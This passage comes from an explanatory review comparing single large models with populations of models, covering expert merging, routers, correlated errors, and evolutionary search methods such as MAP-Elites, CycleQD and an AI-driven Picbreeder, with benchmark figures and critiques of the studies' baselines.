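The same independence could be a weakness if a better mathematics expert ought to help with other tasks. Replacing that expert with one that had extra training raised the mathematics score by 13.0 points and the code score by only 0.3, and reasoning didn't improve. Separation may not be why the other scores barely changed, because when the mathematics specialist was tested outside the combined system, the same training raised its mathematics score by 13.9 points and its reasoning still didn't improve.

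Adding experts did more harm than replacing them. The score on conversation and following instructions fell from 48.9 for the original model to 38.7 for the system with all four new experts. Fully retraining a dense model on all the data also reduced this score, but only to 43.2.

The combined system scored 49.1 overall. A retrained dense model scored 47.8 if retraining repeated only the last stages of training and 50.5 if it also repeated an earlier one. Retraining takes more compute each time developers want to change something, but the dense model takes much less compute to run. The combined system's score came from running all five experts, including the original, on every token. With only three active, its mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 19.5, so it does not divide the work among the experts very well.

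Morrison and colleagues also found that specialists need general training. A mathematics specialist scored 33.6 on mathematics when trained only on mathematical instructions, and 41.9 when trained on a mixture of mathematical and general instructions. They gave every specialist a similar mixture, so each one probably learned some of the same general skills in its own weights. This is the best evidence here for the duplication objection, although nobody has shown that the specialists' mechanisms for these skills differ.

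### Choosing among whole models

The third design leaves the models separate and sends each question to one of them. A simple router works like this:

1. Ask every model a large set of questions and record which ones it answers correctly.
2. Convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. For a new question, find the most similar recorded questions.
4. Use the model that did best on those.

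Such a system shares no weights between models, so each model must have its own arithmetic. In return, developers can replace any model completely.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models. With large commercial and open models, the best routers were about 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or up to 31.7% cheaper at equal accuracy. Several methods didn't beat GPT-5. A commercial router did about 25% worse, though it chose from a different set of models.

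For a pool of 20 small models, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives these averages from the benchmark:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8 |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each set of questions | 73.1 |
| Perfect choice for each question | 91.6 |

Routers therefore do nearly as well as someone who knows which model is best at each kind of test, but they learn little about individual questions. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found the same with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The best routers were nearly tied, and all were at least 10.6 percentage points below a perfect choice of model for each question. Using ten times as much training data and larger, better-trained routers improved accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

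If each model had a few clear strengths, a router should be able to learn them. Routers fail, which suggests that the models' abilities are patchy in ways that are hard to predict from a question. Fracture could produce this pattern, but so could luck, because one of 20 models will often pick the right option for a bad reason. Lu and colleagues checked for random variation on one benchmark by having models answer each question ten times and taking the majority result, and about 93% of the gap remained. Random variation between attempts therefore explains little of the gap on that benchmark, but a model with a faulty method can also be consistently right by accident.

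### How often different models make the same mistakes

Combining models is most useful if they fail on different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

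Some agreement is unsurprising because certain wrong answers are tempting, and people share misconceptions too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, therefore compared models with people. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli estimated how many independent votes they were worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Across three sets of questions, the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for people.

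The majority vote of the nine models was 72.0% accurate on the first set, barely above the best single model at 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An answer counted as an error if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

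Models also make similar errors on tasks other than judging sentences. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but on different questions.

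These results show that models from different companies are less diverse than they look, which limits what a population of current models can offer. They provide little evidence about fracture, because models that learned from similar text could share mistakes whether or not their representations are fractured.

### Teams of copies

Many systems use a team of agents that are copies of one model with different instructions. Such a team can divide up a long task, try several approaches and check its own work. But the copies have the same weights, so they all have the same gaps in their knowledge.

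Giving a model different instructions adds only limited variety to its output. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model wrote less varied programs than those in its training data, and changing the prompt or the randomness of its answers didn't solve the problem.

More attempts can still help when a model has a working mechanism but uses it unreliably, as with the small model that solved nearly all its base-7 sums within 32 attempts.

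## Evolving populations of diverse models

Even models from different companies share many mistakes, so a developer who wants real variety may have to search for it. Kumar and colleagues suggest open-ended search, which collects interesting finds and builds on them without a fixed goal, because this kind of search produced the tidy skull.

Such a search could improve representations even if nobody uses the population afterwards. The skull network produces its image alone, and its good organisation comes from how people found it. The claim that the search improves a single model's representations is separate from the claim that a group of models works better than one, and evidence for either has little bearing on the other.

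### Why open-ended search might help

An open-ended search keeps early discoveries that a search for resemblance to a target would throw away, so a picture of an egg can later become the starting point for a teapot. Later discoveries also inherit features from earlier ones, as the skull inherited its symmetry.

Networks that adapt well should also leave more descendants. Suppose a third of network A's mutated copies are attractive enough to breed from, but only one in thirty of network B's. With 15 offspring each, A averages 5 attractive children and B averages 0.5. If those children also have 15 offspring each, with the same odds, A averages 25 attractive grandchildren and B averages 0.25. Kumar and colleagues expect adaptable networks to take over a population this way, and expect those networks to be modular and close to UFR.

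This last argument depends on the search varying weights, as Picbreeder's did. A search that varied prompts or training data would select for something else.

### Population, goal and taste

Picbreeder had a population of networks, no set goal, and users who chose pictures by taste. A population alone is evidently not enough, at least for finding complex pictures, because Woolley and Stanley's computer search had one and never recovered the skull. Dropping the goal isn't enough either, because most image networks produce shapeless blobs and somebody or something has to pick out the promising ones.

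An automated search therefore needs a substitute for human taste, such as a measure of how much its results differ from one another, a changing set of tasks, or the preferences of an AI model. Starting with small networks and adding to them, as NEAT does, may also matter. Kumar and colleagues think this probably helped users find basic organising principles early.

### How MAP-Elites works

Quality-diversity algorithms look for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. Kumar and colleagues name one of them, MAP-Elites, as a good abstraction of the process behind Picbreeder's discoveries. Its steps, as Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, describe them, are roughly these:

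1. Choose a measure of quality and some measures of behaviour. Divide each measure of behaviour into ranges, which together form a grid of cells.
2. Put the starting solutions into the cells that match their behaviour.
3. Pick two parents from the grid, combine them and change the child slightly at random.
4. Measure the child's quality and behaviour.
5. Keep the child if its cell is empty or if it is better than the solution already there. Then go back to step 3.

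For example, suppose the solutions are language models and quality is their coding score. The grid has four cells, and a model's cell depends on whether it scores at least 30 on database tasks and whether it scores at least 30 on operating-system tasks.

| Model | Coding | Databases | Operating systems | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | 20 | Fills the cell for low scores on both |
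| B | 60 | 40 | 20 | Fills the cell for databases only |
| C, a child of A and B | 66 | 35 | 25 | Replaces B |
| D, another child | 50 | 25 | 35 | Fills the cell for operating systems only |

A search for the best coder would discard D, the worst coder, but MAP-Elites keeps it because no other model in the grid is good at operating-system tasks. A later child of C and D might fill the last cell, which is for models that are good at both coding and operating-system tasks.

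How a model produces its scores doesn't affect its place in the grid. A unified model can therefore gain an advantage over a fractured one with the same scores only through its children.

### One small network for each task

Continual learning is an obvious use for a population. Lu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that an evolving population suits this purpose better than a single unified model. Their system evolves the designs of small image classifiers, meaning the operations they use and the connections between them. It handles each new task as follows:

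1. Train each of ten designs for 10 passes through the task's images and score them.
2. Breed new designs from the best ones, and repeat for ten generations.
3. Train the winning design for 300 passes and store the resulting network permanently.
4. Start the next task with the current population of designs.

The main test used CIFAR-100, a set of pictures of 100 kinds of object, split into ten tasks of ten kinds each. Lu and colleagues compared their system with single-network methods that, like theirs, keep no training pictures from earlier tasks. The table shows accuracy after the last task.

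| Test | Population (%) | Best single-network method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, task known | 86.4 | 73.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, task known | 78.3 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-100, task unknown | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, task unknown | 31.6 | 31.2 |

When the system doesn't know which task a picture belongs to, it runs every network and takes the most confident answer. This works much less well than when the task is known, because a network trained only on animals can confidently misclassify a lorry. Choosing between specialists is the difficult part, as it was for routers.

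The ten networks average 145,000 weights each, for a total of 1.45 million, compared with 11.2 million in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The search multiplies the amount of training by 4.3, because it adds 100 short trainings of 10 passes each to the final 300 passes. But each network needs only about a thirty-fifth of ResNet-18's computation per picture, so the total computation is still modest.

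It is less clear that evolution is responsible for this result. Storing a separate network for each task prevents forgetting however the networks are designed. Lu and colleagues' system was more accurate at every stage than ten separate copies of the larger ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 may be too big for such small tasks. Ten copies of one small, fixed design would have been a better control.

The system also seems to duplicate learning as a tradeoff for avoiding forgetting. The population passes on designs, so each network probably has to learn basic features such as edges for itself. Lu and colleagues didn't look inside the networks to check this.

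### Breeding language models by merging them

Random mutations work poorly on large networks. Sakana AI's *Evolutionary Model Merge* (2024) instead created new models by merging existing ones, and most of the later work comes from the same Japanese company. Merging combines the weights of parent models that started as copies of one base model. If a weight is 1.0 in the base, 1.4 in one parent and 0.8 in the other, an equal mixture gives the child 1.0 + ½(0.4) − ½(0.2) = 1.1.

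CycleQD, a method by Kuroki and colleagues, applies MAP-Elites to model merging and changes which skill counts as quality from one generation to the next. Coding might be the quality measure in one generation and database skill in the next, while the remaining skills define the grid. The researchers began with three specialists trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and ran 1,200 generations. Their settings mix the two parents almost equally in each merge, so the variety comes mostly from the choice of parents and from small random changes to the merged weights.

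| Model | Coding | Databases | Operating systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 67.3 | 5.3 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
| One model trained on all the data | 67.3 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| Plain average of the specialists | 72.9 | 24.7 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| NSGA-II, another evolutionary method | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.0 | 41.6 | 38.5 | 53.7 |

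CycleQD beat the conventionally trained model by 5.4 points, but the comparison wasn't equal. CycleQD took about 410 GPU hours, not counting the training of the specialists, while the conventional model took about 200. CycleQD also selected models by their scores on half of the test problems before the researchers tested the result on the other half. The conventional model was trained only to predict text, and the researchers didn't tune how much of its data came from each subject. Reinforcement learning on the same scores would have been a stronger baseline. CycleQD's lead over NSGA-II is only 0.8 points, and the table has no margins of error.

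CycleQD produces hundreds of models, but the reported scores are for a single model made by merging the best one from each grid. The experiment therefore tests evolving a population as a way to train one model, which is closer to how Picbreeder produced the skull than to using a team of specialists.

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) replaced the grid with competition. Models that solve the same training problem share a fixed amount of credit. If four models solve a problem, each gets a quarter of a point, while a model that solves a problem alone gets a whole point. Rare skills therefore survive without anyone defining them in advance. The method also tends to pair each parent with a model that solves problems the parent cannot.

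They merged a mathematics specialist with an agent trained to shop on websites, each with 7 billion parameters. The merged model averaged 63.5 on the two tests, compared with 60.1 for MAP-Elites, and each method ran on four GPUs for about a day. But the mathematics score fell from the specialist's 74.2 to 40.2. Keeping both parents and sending each question to the right one would have averaged 81.6, though it would take twice the storage. Choosing the right parent would be simple because a mathematics problem is easy to tell from a shopping task.

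### Letting the tasks evolve too

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus et al., 2026) cites the fracture hypothesis as one reason not to rely on a single large model for everything. Its system, AC/DC, comes closer to dropping the fixed goal because a large language model writes new tasks while merging produces new models. The tasks get harder or easier depending on how many of the current models succeed. At the end, the system selects a team of three or eight models.

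The main measure is coverage, the share of questions that at least one member of the team answers correctly. A large team can score high on coverage by chance alone, since eight random guessers would cover 90% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75⁸). The most informative comparison is therefore with one ordinary model that answers eight times. Teams of eight beat this baseline by 2.0% on average, but most of the gain came from one family, DeepSeek, where it was 7.0%. In the three Qwen families, the difference ranged from −1.0% to 1.5%.

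The teams also beat a much larger model by 10.2%, but the larger model answered only once. When each team had to choose one answer, teams of eight beat the larger model in two of the four families. They scored below GPT-4o in all four, by 7.2% on average.

More encouragingly, evolving the tasks along with the models raised the coverage of eight-model teams by 3.6% over evolving the models on a fixed set of tasks. This is some evidence that changing the tasks produces more varied skills, though it doesn't show that the models have better representations.

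### Replacing Picbreeder's users with AI

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, co-written by Akarsh Kumar, kept Picbreeder's population but replaced the people choosing pictures with vision-language models. In each session an agent, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw 100 pictures from a shared archive and either continued from one or started from scratch. In each of 20 generations it chose parents from 15 pictures, and then it published one picture. Other copies of the model rated the archive. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated every setting six times.

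The agents had a loose goal, because they were instructed to evolve pictures that resemble familiar objects. People using the original site were never given that instruction. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* nonetheless describes the search as having no target image and no explicit definition of progress.

One measure, recall, rewards that by scoring how well the best picture in the archive fits each of 1,824 common object names. Visual coverage measures how widely the pictures spread out in an image model's representation, and semantic coverage does the same for one-sentence captions. Tree balance is higher when the pictures' family tree branches more evenly.

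| Setting | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: one earlier step in memory | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| A quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Ten earlier steps in memory | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Whole session in memory | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
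| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Everything random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Human archive | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

Some randomness made the archives more varied, but too much made the pictures hard to recognise. Without memory, agents kept publishing duplicates. With ten steps of memory, they became fixated, and several runs filled with nearly identical pictures of soda cans seen from above. Agents that remembered the whole session regained some variety, but they were also told to publish something new, so memory may not be the reason.

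Giving the agents different personalities helped most. With only ten personalities, each agent tended to stay in its own part of the archive. One was looking for the red of terracotta and published many plain red squares. With 1,000 personalities, an agent seldom found its favourite kind of picture in the sample and probably had to build on something else.

 

The largest group nearly matches people on these numbers. But the coverage measures don't separate variety from noise very well, since a random search scored almost the same as the default agents. In the runs with 1,000 personalities, 10% to 20% of the pictures were fine-grained, uninterpretable patterns that hardly appeared in other settings, and these may have raised the scores. When the researchers compared the archives by eye, they found the human one clearly more varied and refined.

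The human line that led to a car went from a face to an eye to a frog, while the agents' line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Newer models weren't necessarily better at this. A preview of Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and tended to keep returning to mushrooms. A run with full memory and as many pictures as the human archive costs about $10,000, which is expensive given that each network draws only one small picture.

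The evidence that the agents' search reduced fracture comes from a single network, which draws a rough skull. The researchers changed each of its weights by up to 1, up or down, and displayed the changes that altered the picture most. Most of the results still looked like skulls. This skull came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model that tended to fill its archives with abstract patterns. Good taste may therefore matter less for smooth variation than repeated mutation and selection, but one example isn't enough to establish this. The skull was also a different and cruder picture than the one gradient descent had to copy.

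### Performance, fracture, repair and scale

A population of models would be a credible alternative to one large model if it performed better with the same resources, its representations were less fractured, it was easier to repair, and it worked at scale. The table shows how thoroughly each study tested these conditions.

| Study | Size of each model | Equal-cost comparison with one model | Inspection for fracture | Test of repair |
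|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 145,000 weights | Partial | None | Adding tasks only |
| Kuroki and colleagues | 8 billion | None | None | Side effects only |
| Abrantes and colleagues | 7 billion | None | None | Side effects only |
| Dai and colleagues | 7 to 14 billion | Equal number of answers | None | None |
| *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* | One picture each | None | One skull | None |

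The best evidence for diversity with resources held equal comes from a different use of populations. In *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026), several language models proposed changes to solutions in a quality-diversity search. With the same total number of model calls, the mixed group filled 80.6% of the grid's cells, compared with 63.0% for a single-node search. It also beat equally large groups of identical models, so running searches in parallel doesn't explain the whole gain. However, the language models themselves didn't evolve, and their representations didn't change.

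Checking small networks for fracture would take little compute. The AI Picbreeder runs produced thousands of image networks, and a computer could score their activation maps for symmetry. Comparing networks selected by people, by AI agents or at random, for pictures of similar complexity, would help separate the effect of the selector's taste from the effect of the population.

There are only hints that merging models can repair fractured representations. The coding specialist in the CycleQD experiment kept 57% of the base model's score on general reasoning, while the final merged model kept 95%. Abrantes and colleagues evolved an image generator using only Japanese prompts, and it still understood English. But merging may preserve abilities simply because it dilutes each parent's changes, and most of the image generator's parents had trained mainly on English. A real test would correct a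 faulty method of arithmetic in one model, breed from it, and check whether its descendants inherit the correction in every subject.

This approach faces its hardest test at scale, because every language model in these populations was first trained with conventional gradient descent and could carry over fractures from that training. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method mostly recombines skills and that the starting models limit what it can find. Merging also works best on similar models. When Kuroki and colleagues merged six pairs of image models, the similarity between the models in each pair correlated with success at 0.83. A population that reproduces by merging therefore can't become very diverse without its models losing the ability to merge.

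Evolving large models from the start would avoid inherited fractures, but it would need a replacement for random mutation. The skull took 74 generations of 15 pictures each, or about 1,100 candidates. Mutating an image network takes almost no computation, whereas each new variant of a language model might need its own round of training. Kumar and colleagues say nobody yet has a definitive way to combine open-ended search with gradient descent in large models.
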